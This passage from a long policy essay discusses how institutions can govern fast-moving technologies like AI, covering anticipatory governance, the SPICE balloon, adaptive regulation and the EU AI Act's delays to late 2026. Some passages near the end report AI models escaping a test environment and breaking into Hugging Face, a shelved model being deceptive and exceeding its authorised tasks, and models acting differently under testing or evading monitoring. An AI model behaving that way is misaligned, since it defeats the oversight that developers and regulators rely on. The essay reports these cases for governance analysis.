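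John and MacAskill don't mention AI or the speed of technology either. They want research institutes with very broad mandates that can adapt to changing circumstances "over long periods of time". They expect their most ambitious proposal, a house of parliament for future generations, to take decades or centuries.

This gap exists because these writers are mainly concerned with short-termism, the failure of politicians to look far enough ahead. With AI, part of the trouble is a separate problem, that institutions take too long to respond. Freeing officials from elections may help them look further ahead, but it doesn't make them any quicker. It may even make them slower, because nobody can vote them out for acting slowly.

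### In defence of slow institutions

Acting slowly has advantages, including better deliberation. John and MacAskill complain that the 24-hour news cycle forces politicians to respond to events almost instantly, and that legislatures pass huge bills long before anyone can discuss them in full. Hasty decisions can also be too restrictive. Chesterman gives the example of American stem-cell research, which he says fell behind after religious lobbyists secured a moratorium in 2001.

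A slow body may also be more independent, because journalists who need a story today and lobbyists who need a vote this week have little hold over an office that will report in three years. González-Ricoy is sceptical of the general claim, because freedom from elections doesn't make officials care about the future. He cites research suggesting that judges and central bankers are no less partisan than ordinary citizens. Independence is also fragile where the government sets the body's budget, as it does every year for the Welsh Commissioner.

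The most distinctive advantage of a slow body is its institutional memory. Developers and ministers are now promising that AI data centres will bring benefits such as investment and grid connections. By 2031 most of those ministers will have moved on, and the models the centres were built to run will be obsolete. An office that recorded the promises could check whether they were kept, and use the results when the next developer made similar ones. But it would have to survive long enough to do so. Jones and colleagues report that the British government easily abolished its Sustainable Development Commission, whose independence had no basis in statute.

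John and MacAskill describe the Office of Technology Assessment, a slow-working body that produced about 750 studies on technology for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. This is good evidence that careful studies can influence decisions about technology. But some members of Congress complained that the studies came too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and Congress closed the office in 1995.

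The sociologist Hartmut Rosa and the political theorist William Scheuerman give reasons to doubt that slow institutions can keep these advantages. Rosa argues that technology, social change and the pace of everyday life all speed one another up. Democratic debate can't speed up in the same way, so politics falls behind the rest of society. An article on Rosa's ideas in the development magazine D+C warns that a policy may be out of date by the time a government implements it, most clearly in digital technology.

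Scheuerman is more concerned with who gains power when decisions have to be made quickly. IPS Journal's *Welcome to high speed democracy* quotes his view that liberal democracy has been "dependent on slow rather than fast passage of time", and argues that under time pressure power passes to a few people in the executive while parliaments and courts lose influence. If this is right and a future-generations body is slow, ministers and companies will decide without it.

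The evidence for this is thin. *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal by van Kersbergen, objects that Rosa's theory lacks causal and empirical precision, and that the work on democracy that Scheuerman began is too speculative to have inspired solid empirical research. Executives aren't reliably fast either. The Welsh Government, for example, was slow to reply to Walker's 2025 report. Finland's committee has also lasted through more than 30 years of supposed acceleration, though that doesn't show it has had influence. Few people would defend slowness everywhere, and even the IPS Journal article says that a sluggish response to a pandemic would amount to a crime.

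Rosa and Scheuerman may also underestimate how often a government can make other people wait. When Welsh ministers stopped Cardiff Council from approving a data centre, the developer could not build until they had decided, so they didn't have to think any faster. The pause Walker calls for would do the same across the whole country. In terms of the first section, a pause postpones entrenchment (*E*) without changing the time to act (*L*). This works for a building that needs planning permission, but not for a model that a company abroad can publish without asking anyone in Wales.

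## What does anticipatory governance propose, and has it worked?

A body that is too slow to react to AI may still be able to prepare others to act. Researchers who study new technologies have tried to do this since the early 2000s, mostly with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Their approach, called anticipatory governance, means building a society's capacity to explore a technology's possible futures and steer it while that is still possible. Scientists who took part often began to think differently about their work, and many changed how they did it. Examples of a technology changing direction as a result are much harder to find.

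### From technology assessment to anticipatory governance

Technology assessment is the study of how a technology is likely to affect society, usually to advise a parliament. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) traces an early version of the idea to a 1947 report by the American economist John Steelman. He wanted social scientists to work alongside natural scientists so that they could solve some problems as they arose and prevent others.

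The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, was less ambitious and had little contact with the laboratories developing the technologies it studied. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* adds that the office never learned to draw on the informed views of ordinary people. Europeans tried to fix both weaknesses. From the 1980s the Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and then writes recommendations. Dutch researchers developed "constructive" technology assessment, which gives the findings to a technology's designers so they can treat social effects as design criteria, like cost or weight.

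Guston and Sarewitz wanted to begin even earlier, during the research itself. In their "real-time" version, social scientists study similar past technologies, map who is researching what, track public attitudes, and bring scientists and citizens together to discuss scenarios. One of their examples is a crystal with tiny pores that could trap air pollution if released, but people would also breathe it in. If early discussions showed that this frightened people, chemists could look for another design before anyone had invested in the first one.

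They expected this approach to take several decades to gain broad acceptance, as energy efficiency had. That is a long time for a method meant to keep up with new technology.

In the same article, Guston and Sarewitz wrote that the spread of technology is "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston later gave the phrase a new meaning that didn't depend on prediction. Barben, Fisher and colleagues, including Guston, adopted it for their own programme in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008). Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014) quotes their description of it as the ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the issues that new technologies raise. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) stresses timing, defining it as a capacity to manage technologies "while such management is still possible".

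Leon Fuerth, formerly Vice President Al Gore's national security adviser, developed a separate version for governments. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), he calls it "forward engagement". In a 2012 report he recommended that the White House connect foresight to policymaking, get agencies to work as a network, and check whether policies were having the effects it intended. His version was meant for any fast and complicated problem, not just new technologies, and for presidents more than laboratories. Researchers have tested Guston's version far more.

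### Several futures instead of one forecast

In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) insists that anticipating is different from predicting. He connects the word anticipation with "capacity", and wants people to discuss several plausible futures without deciding which will happen.

Suppose a city is considering delivery robots. A forecaster might predict 5,000 of them by 2032. People in an anticipatory workshop might instead discuss separate futures in which robots crowd the pavements, local shops close, or the operator goes bankrupt and abandons its machines. Even if none of these happens, the city may discover that it has no power to limit robots on pavements, and it can do something about that now.

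This avoids part of Collingridge's objection to forecasting, because the workshop can be useful even when every scenario is wrong. But somebody still has to think of the scenarios, and nobody in 1930 would have suggested damage to the ozone layer.

Guston's approach is one of four kinds of anticipatory governance that Muiderman distinguishes in a thesis at Utrecht University. Guston prepares for several plausible futures. Some people instead try to work out the most probable future and reduce its risks. Others use imagined futures to rally people behind a change they want, and a fourth group studies how claims about the future influence what people do today. A government that announces "anticipatory governance" could be planning any of these.

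### What people actually do

In 2003 Congress required the American nanotechnology programme to study social effects and seek regular public input. The National Science Foundation then gave Arizona State University $6.2 million over five years for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which Guston directed. Its work combined foresight, public engagement, and efforts to bring social questions into laboratory research.

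For foresight, the centre's staff wrote short scenes about imaginary nanotechnology products, which scientists checked for technical mistakes. The staff also ran scenario workshops, including one with a group designing a tabletop device to detect signs of disease in small samples of blood, urine or saliva before the patient felt ill. Guston reports that this workshop led the researchers to change the focus of their work.

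The main exercise in public engagement was a National Citizens' Technology Forum in the spring of 2008. Seventy-four people at six places across the United States discussed the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, partly in person and partly online. Guston concludes that ordinary people can make discerning judgments about a technology that is still emerging, though he concedes that concerns about the online part and the demands on participants were reasonable. No agency had promised to act on what the participants decided.

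Integration means that social scientists work closely with researchers, often in their laboratories. Guston thinks the three activities depend on one another. For example, citizens need scenarios to discuss, and social scientists in the laboratory need to know what citizens care about.

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a closely related framework for responsible innovation, with four dimensions:

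- **Anticipation:** asking what effects a project might have, including ones nobody intends.
- **Reflexivity:** examining one's own purposes and assumptions.
- **Inclusion:** listening to people outside the project.
- **Responsiveness:** changing the project in the light of all this.

Responsiveness is the hardest dimension to achieve, because an organisation can hold workshops, examine its assumptions and consult the public without changing anything. It also matters most for the Collingridge dilemma. Foresight may bring forward the time when people recognise a harm (*K*), but this helps only if somebody then acts.

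### Social scientists in the laboratory

Laboratories provide the most systematic evidence. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, compare a technology's development to a river. Governments decide what to fund upstream and regulate products downstream. In between, researchers make thousands of small decisions that hardly anyone else sees. Midstream modulation means getting researchers to consider society in those decisions and adjust their work as they go.

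A social scientist spends about 12 weeks in the laboratory and regularly discusses current decisions with the researchers. Suppose a chemist is choosing a solvent. The social scientist asks what problem or opportunity prompted the choice, what the chemist is taking into account, what the alternatives are, and what might follow from each, including for people outside the laboratory. The social scientist doesn't recommend an answer. At first the chemist may be unaware of some influences on the choice, such as a supplier's habits. Later the chemist may notice them and then start to use them deliberately.

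Many researchers initially deny that they have any choices to make. In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2012) quote a laboratory director who said, "We don't really make decisions around here." After working through the questions, a researcher in the same study concluded, "I guess this really is a decision!"

After a 33-month trial in one laboratory, Erik Fisher tested the method more widely in a programme called Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR. It ran from 2009 to 2014 with $543,030 from the National Science Foundation, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*. It grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. In his final report, reposted by the website Grantome, Fisher states that researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies, discussed values more in 83%,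 and made practical changes to procedures or research direction in 66%.

The social scientists were free to use Fisher's set of questions or not, which allows a rough comparison. (The numbers of studies in the last two columns follow from his percentages.)

| Use of the questions | Studies | Recorded more discussion of social aspects | Recorded changes in research practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or occasional | 22 | 21 | 20 |
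| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |

This is a large difference, but the questions may not have caused all of it. Social scientists may have been more likely to keep asking them in friendly laboratories, so the researchers' attitude could explain both the use of the questions and the changes. The social scientists were also recording the effects of their own visits. A better test would assign the method to laboratories at random and have someone else look for changes.

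In one laboratory the conversations led to a new approach to an experiment that had failed, and in another they shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. Such results help to explain why scientists welcomed the visitors, but a more efficient laboratory doesn't necessarily make a more desirable technology. It may even bring the technology to market sooner, leaving less time to reconsider it.

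Most of these studies took place in universities, but Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried the method at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. Flipse interviewed five of its researchers 12 times each. They were designing a way to use microbes to make a component from renewable materials instead of oil. He added economic questions to the usual technical and social ones, since a company can't ignore costs. By the end, the researchers were more aware of the social and ethical sides of their work, and all five saw thinking about them as part of their job.

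The study shows that the method can work in a willing company. But the company chose the five researchers, nobody compared them with colleagues who had no visitor, and their project already had an environmental purpose. Flipse and colleagues suggest including social and ethical aspects in the performance indicators that companies use to judge innovation. This seems sensible, because a researcher who learns to ask good questions will probably stop asking them if the company rewards only speed.

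### The SPICE balloon

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, is the best-known case in which responsible innovation affected a large project. Britain's public research councils began funding it in 2010 to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The scientists planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose, to learn how such a hose behaves in the wind. The water could not have affected the climate.

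The research councils required the test to pass a stage gate, a point at which a project has to satisfy reviewers before it can continue. The panel included natural scientists and engineers, a social scientist and an adviser to an environmental group. It applied five criteria:

1. The scientists had identified the risks and could manage them.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. They had explained clearly what the project was for.
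4. They had described possible future uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them.
5. They had a way of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

An ordinary safety review would have covered little more than the first two. When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied with those but wanted more work on the other three. In September the councils postponed the test to allow time for it. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, and dozens of other organisations called on the government to cancel the test.

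Matthew Watson, the scientist leading SPICE, cancelled the test in May 2012. The main reasons he gave were that no rules existed for such experiments and that people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology before SPICE received its funding. The patent application created a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

The stage gate therefore delayed the test rather than forbidding it, which gave the scientists and their critics time to deal with questions that an ordinary safety review would have missed. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten drew on the case for their framework, but they are not entirely neutral judges because they had been involved in the process.

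It is less clear that cancelling the test was right. In public workshops on SPICE, Nick Pidgeon and his colleagues found that almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, although very few were fully comfortable with using particles to deal with climate change. They apparently distinguished between learning about a technology and committing to it. In terms of option value, a test with a balloon and some water would have closed off very few choices and might have produced useful knowledge. But opponents feared that even a harmless test would start a programme that later governments would find hard to stop.

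The cancellation didn't stop the field for long either. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the authorities. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. It required public consultation and published environmental assessments before any outdoor experiment, and SPICE may have influenced those requirements. The review changed one project and perhaps the standards for later ones, but a private company could ignore those standards.

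### Has any technology changed direction?

Public engagement has occasionally influenced what governments fund. In 2008 the main British funder of engineering research asked members of the public about possible medical uses of nanotechnology. They liked devices that would help people look after their own health, and were warier of devices that would diagnose and treat a patient automatically. The funder took account of these views when it invited research proposals. The consultation therefore affected which projects got money, and not only how laboratories worked, but this was one funding round in one country.

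Attempts to spread responsible innovation through whole research systems have been disappointing. The European Union made it a theme of Horizon 2020, a research programme worth nearly €80 billion. In 2020 Peter Novitzky and colleagues reported in *Science* that the EU promoted the idea in principle but implemented it poorly.

Nobody can know how nanotechnology would have developed without Guston's centre. Nanotechnology has caused less public conflict than genetically modified food did, but this may be because manufacturers mostly used it in unremarkable products such as coatings and sunscreens. Guston concluded in 2014 that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution but can "contribute to bending the long arc of technoscience" in a humane direction. That claim is hard to disprove, because a technology that turned out badly might have turned out worse without anticipatory governance.

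There is therefore good evidence that anticipatory governance changes individual researchers, fair evidence that it changes laboratory procedures, occasional evidence that it changes funding, and hardly any that it changes whole technologies. The lack of evidence on whole technologies doesn't prove that the approach fails, because funders have rarely paid anyone to follow a technology for the twenty years it would take to find out.

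### The OECD's framework and AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* for governments in 2024. The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence means foresight, technology assessment and similar ways of finding out where a technology is going. The framework covers regulation and relations between countries more fully than Guston's programme does, and a university centre has little influence over either.

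The OECD has also applied these ideas to AI. A November 2024 report, based on the work of its expert group on AI futures, set out ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. A 2025 paper, *Steering AI's Future*, discussed AI under the framework's five headings. These documents give officials a reasonable list of things to do, but a government that agrees with every item can still take three years to pass a law. It is too early to tell whether countries that use the framework act sooner than those that don't.

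Recent academic work has produced new methods more than new results. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose running experiments on technologies that don't yet exist. Volunteers use a simulation of the technology while researchers vary its features or the rules around it and measure how people behave. One example is their own studies of driverless cars, which began before anyone could buy one. People wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. A regulator would want to know about this conflict before the cars went on sale.

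This improves on ordinary scenarios because the results can surprise the people who run it. The main weakness, which Rahwan and colleagues discuss at length, is that volunteers may not behave like future users. Watching someone try a simulated AI companion for an hour teaches us little about how people would behave if they had relied on one since childhood.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 countries and other jurisdictions on how well prepared they are for the possibility that an AI system might be able to feel pleasure or suffer. Britain ranks first with only 49 points out of 100. In every jurisdiction, research is the strongest category and the readiness of professionals is the weakest. The index is a fairly pure example of anticipatory governance because it measures a capacity that countries may never need. However, language models helped produce the scores, and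 nobody can yet check whether a country with a high score would respond any better.

Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, imagine a "Quantum Risk Simulator" that would continually update the probabilities of harm from quantum computers, and suggest that similar tools could be used for AI. They present it as a thought experiment, so there are no results to judge. Somebody would also have to supply the initial probabilities, which is the same difficulty that calculations of option value face.

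### Does speculation crowd out the present?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has argued since 2007 that people who worry about imaginary technologies have less attention left for real ones. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he gives the example of fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas from rock by injecting fluid at high pressure. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they were looking for the future of energy in the latest scientific developments.

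Nordmann objects to treating a transformed future world as something people can know about in advance. He accepts preparation, such as firefighters training for a plane crashing into a power station, which is possible because planes have crashed before. Like Kudina and Verbeek, he expects people's values to change with their technology, so he considers it paternalistic to judge a future world on behalf of its inhabitants. He would rather people imagined alternative worlds and asked whether they would like to live in them, without claiming that any of them will come about.

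Guston replies that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present may help present injustices continue. Decisions about research are partly decisions about the future, and scientists and investors already make them based on their own hopeful scenarios. If nobody else speculates, those scenarios are the only ones available. Guston's workshops also don't require anyone to believe in a particular future, so they are more like Nordmann's thought experiments than his criticism suggests.

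Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against crowding out in public opinion. It doesn't settle the matter for a small public office, where someone who spends a month on scenarios has a month less for other work. The Welsh Commissioner's staff made this kind of choice when they put food ahead of AI.

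Nordmann's example of firefighters is also less reassuring for AI than for power stations. Some possible harms from AI, such as a computer failure in a hospital, resemble past accidents, and people can prepare for those without much speculation. Others have no precedent, and preparing only for what has happened before would mean accepting the information problem in full.

### Participation and accountability

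Members of the public who take part in these exercises usually have no power over the result. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement has remained marginal, while governments and companies make the important commitments elsewhere and often earlier. Organisers who invite the participants and choose the question can also leave out the options that matter most. For instance, they might ask people how Wales should use AI in its schools without asking whether schools should use it at all.

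SPICE partly supports this criticism. The invited participants mostly accepted the test, while some of the strongest pressure against it came from self-organised campaigners. A randomly chosen panel often represents the public better than campaigners do, but officials can ignore a panel more easily than a campaign. Panels would be harder to ignore if the officials who invited them had to publish a response, as Welsh public bodies must after a formal review by the Commissioner.

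Genus and Stirling mainly criticize writers on responsible innovation for neglecting accountability. These writers discuss how scientists and funders can become more thoughtful, but say much less about who can hold them to account if they don't. They also tend to ask how to pursue a technology responsibly rather than whether a different technology would solve the same problem better.

Researchers in the STIR studies were free to ignore anything that came out of the conversations, so no citizen or regulator gained any control over them. But a more demanding social scientist might have achieved less. Fisher and Guston describe researchers who were wary at first because they feared that the social scientist had come to enforce unhelpful notions of "ethics". Some of them opened up only after several weeks. A voluntary method is good for finding out what goes on in a laboratory but not for stopping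 it, so it makes sense to have the social scientist help researchers think and leave a funder or regulator with real powers to set the limits.

### Can these methods reach private AI companies?

Speed is less of an obstacle than one might expect. A 12-week laboratory study is short compared with a Future Generations Report. At the latest rate of doubling, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows by about 70% in 12 weeks, and a study of how a company makes decisions would still be useful at the end of that time. The SPICE review was slower, with eleven months between the panel's meeting and the cancellation, long enough for task length to increase eightfold. The delay didn't matter for SPICE because the balloon stayed on the ground in the meantime, but an AI company has no such reason to wait.

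The bigger difference is that the leading AI companies raise their own money, so no research council can hold up a release. Britain's research councils could insist on a stage gate because they were funding SPICE, and Congress could require social research because it was funding nanotechnology. Some AI companies have adopted rules that resemble stage gates, promising to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. But the company usually writes the criteria, judges whether it has met them and can change them later. The SPICE panel could ask for more work because it was separate from the scientists whose test it judged.

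Access depends on the company's goodwill too. DSM let a social scientist in under a confidentiality agreement, and an AI company could do the same, but it could also choose which teams the researcher visited and what they published. Even employees' positions can be insecure. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Rahwan and colleagues note that technology companies disclose little about how they use behavioural research and have few incentives to publish their own.

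Companies have experimented with public participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, and Anthropic trained a test model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the set it used for its public models. Participation therefore changed a commercial product within months, at a stage when changes were easy to make, but the change was small and the company was free to refuse it.

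Fisher's questions would suit a few of the most important decisions in an AI company. For example, if engineers were about to reward a model for keeping users in conversation, a visitor could ask what else they might reward, who would be affected, and how they would notice if lonely users began to depend on the model. The engineers could change the reward that week, whereas a regulator might discover the problem two years later. But awareness alone is unlikely to be enough if managers judge the engineers by how long users stay.

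Governments have more influence where companies need something from them, such as a contract, access to public data or computers, or permission to build. A Welsh health board that wants to buy an AI system could hold a scenario workshop with nurses and patients before it writes the contract, then require the supplier to respond to the problems they raise. The Future Generations Commissioner could help design such workshops without new powers. This would affect how Welsh hospitals use AI, and perhaps what suppliers offer them, but it would not give anyone in Wales a say in how the next model is trained.

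## How can rules and reviews be made to keep up with AI?

Anticipatory governance is meant to help people notice a problem sooner, and adaptive regulation is meant to shorten the time they then take to act (*L*). An adaptive rule includes a procedure for changing it, either on a schedule or when a stated event occurs, so lawmakers can settle some of the arguments before a change becomes urgent.

Governments praise this idea more often than they use it. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen searched American environmental, health and safety regulation for what they called "planned adaptation". They counted a programme only if it revised its rules when new knowledge appeared and also took steps to produce that knowledge, and they found few examples. Producing the knowledge is probably the harder condition to meet, because research costs money and ordering a review does not.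 A scheduled review of leaded petrol in the 1930s, for example, would have had little independent research to draw on.

### Reviews and expiry dates

The simplest adaptive rule sets a date for its own review. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years. For particles such as soot, the agency completed reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012, an average gap of a little over eight years, and it finished the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued. Congress then funded a large research programme on particles, with an independent committee to advise on priorities. This system comes close to meeting both of the survey's conditions, but its reviews still fell well behind schedule.

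An expiry clause is stricter, because the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put an end date of December 2005 on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The clause forced Congress to vote on the provisions but couldn't make members reconsider them. Expiry suits a restriction that a government adopts on weak evidence and might regret. It is riskier for a safety rule, since opponents can end the rule just by delaying renewal until the date passes.

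### Details that regulators can change

A legislature can also set the aim of a law and let a regulator or an expert body set the numbers. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs does something similar between countries. If a chemical is already on the treaty's list, governments can agree to phase it out sooner, and the change binds every member about six months after formal notice, without each country ratifying it. In 1990 they set an end date of 2000 for CFCs in rich countries, and in 1992 they brought it forward to 1996. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years to inform these decisions.

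Adding a new chemical to the list is much slower, because countries have to ratify the amendment. This is a weakness of delegation in general, which works well for changing a known number but badly for handling a kind of problem the original law didn't mention.

### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm test a new product on a limited number of customers, often with some rules relaxed, and watches what happens. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one in 2016. In its first two rounds, 146 firms applied and the regulator accepted 50. About 90% of the firms that finished their trials in the first round continued towards a wider launch.

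These figures show that firms found the sandbox useful, but not how well it catches harmful products. A regulator that has helped a firm for six months may find it awkward to be strict with that firm afterwards. Small trials also miss harms that appear only at large scale, like those of CFCs. The leading AI developers have little reason to apply, since they can already release a product to hundreds of millions of people.

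### Rules with a trigger

Under a rule that operates almost automatically, American stock exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020. The rule works because everyone sees the same number at the same moment, nobody can easily dispute it, and the exchanges agreed on the response beforehand. The halt is also short, so a false alarm does little harm.

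A rule for AI could take effect when a model passes a test of, say, its ability to break into computers. But experts disagree about what such tests measure, and the developer, which often runs them, might have to hold back a product worth billions if the model passes. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### How the EU AI Act fell behind

The European Union's AI Act uses all of these designs except a general expiry date. Its history is the best available evidence of how they work for AI.

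| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed the Act, with no chapter on general-purpose models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| July 2024 | The EU published the final Act, with a chapter on general-purpose models |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of these models began |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk systems |
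| July 2026 | The amendment took effect, six days before many of those rules would have applied |
| August 2026 | The Commission gained powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | New dates for the high-risk rules |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk", for example, while a spam filter is not. This fits a general-purpose model badly, because the same model can rank applicants, write poems and filter spam. When ChatGPT appeared 19 months into the negotiations, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still working on the text, so they could add a chapter. If they had passed the law quickly, say in early 2022, it would have been out of date within the year.

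The negotiators then chose to identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

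The Commission may need to change the training-compute threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in July 2024 would take about an eighth as many in July 2026, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips allow a growing number of ordinary developers to train models above it. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities, but raise it to avoid burdening too many developers. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, which helps but requires judgement as well as calculation.

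### Why the high-risk rules were late

The rules on high-risk systems fell behind because several other organisations had to finish their work first. The Act states what such a system must achieve, and European standards bodies write the technical details. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The rest are still in development. National governments were late too. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

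The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, cites both delays in its preamble as reasons for postponement. It postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and by 12 months for AI inside products such as lifts.

The Act set a fixed starting date for duties that depended on standards with no reliable date. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025) proposed to fix this by starting the high-risk rules a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

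The amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. So the EU can change AI law fairly fast, at least when many governments and companies want a delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly bought time. She believes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. Someone who wants stricter rules could make the same complaint about the amendment, because a delay doesn't resolve how strict the rules should be.

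The amendment also tightened the Act's list of banned practices by adding AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. Parliament and the Council cited the Commission's duty under the Act to reconsider the list regularly. According to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*, this is the ninth banned practice, and the ban takes effect in December 2026. That is about eleven months after the January 2026 outcry over people using the chatbot Grok to make such pictures of women, but seven and a half years after an app called DeepNude did the same thing in June 2019. The scheduled review gave lawmakers a reason to act, but the scandal and a bill already in progress probably did more to bring about the ban.

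The amendment weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore isn't quite right to state that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

### Where the Act stands in late 2026

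Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

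The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That was quick for a public body, but the Office still learned late about the year's best-known incident. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post.

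By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents and was still collecting answers, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check, for instance, how much computation a developer used and whether its test results are accurate.

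### Companies that set their own triggers

Some AI companies have promised to take specific steps when a model reaches a stated level of ability. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. This approach puts the burden on the developer to show that a model is safe, as the health experts of 1925 had wanted for lead.

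OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

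OpenAI stopped the release before anyone outside the company could use the model, so entrenchment (*E*) had not begun. No regulator could have acted this quickly, and nobody had to pass a law or answer a request for information. OpenAI evidently gave up some revenue by stopping the release. This is evidence that a trigger can work inside a company.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence about what will happen when safety and profit conflict more sharply. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons for the decision. A model that served its customers well but also helped criminals would be a harder test. Outsiders hear about the model a company shelved, but they may never hear about one that narrowly failed a test that the company then decided was too strict. OpenAI also judged the model against its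 own standard, which it can change. In 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so one careless company could lead others to loosen their standards.

A law can reduce this problem while keeping most of the speed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish safety plans, follow them, and explain any important change within 30 days. A developer can still set a low standard, but it can't lower it secretly. Giving outside testers the right to see a model before release would also improve the judging, as a separate panel did for the SPICE balloon.

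### Interim updates

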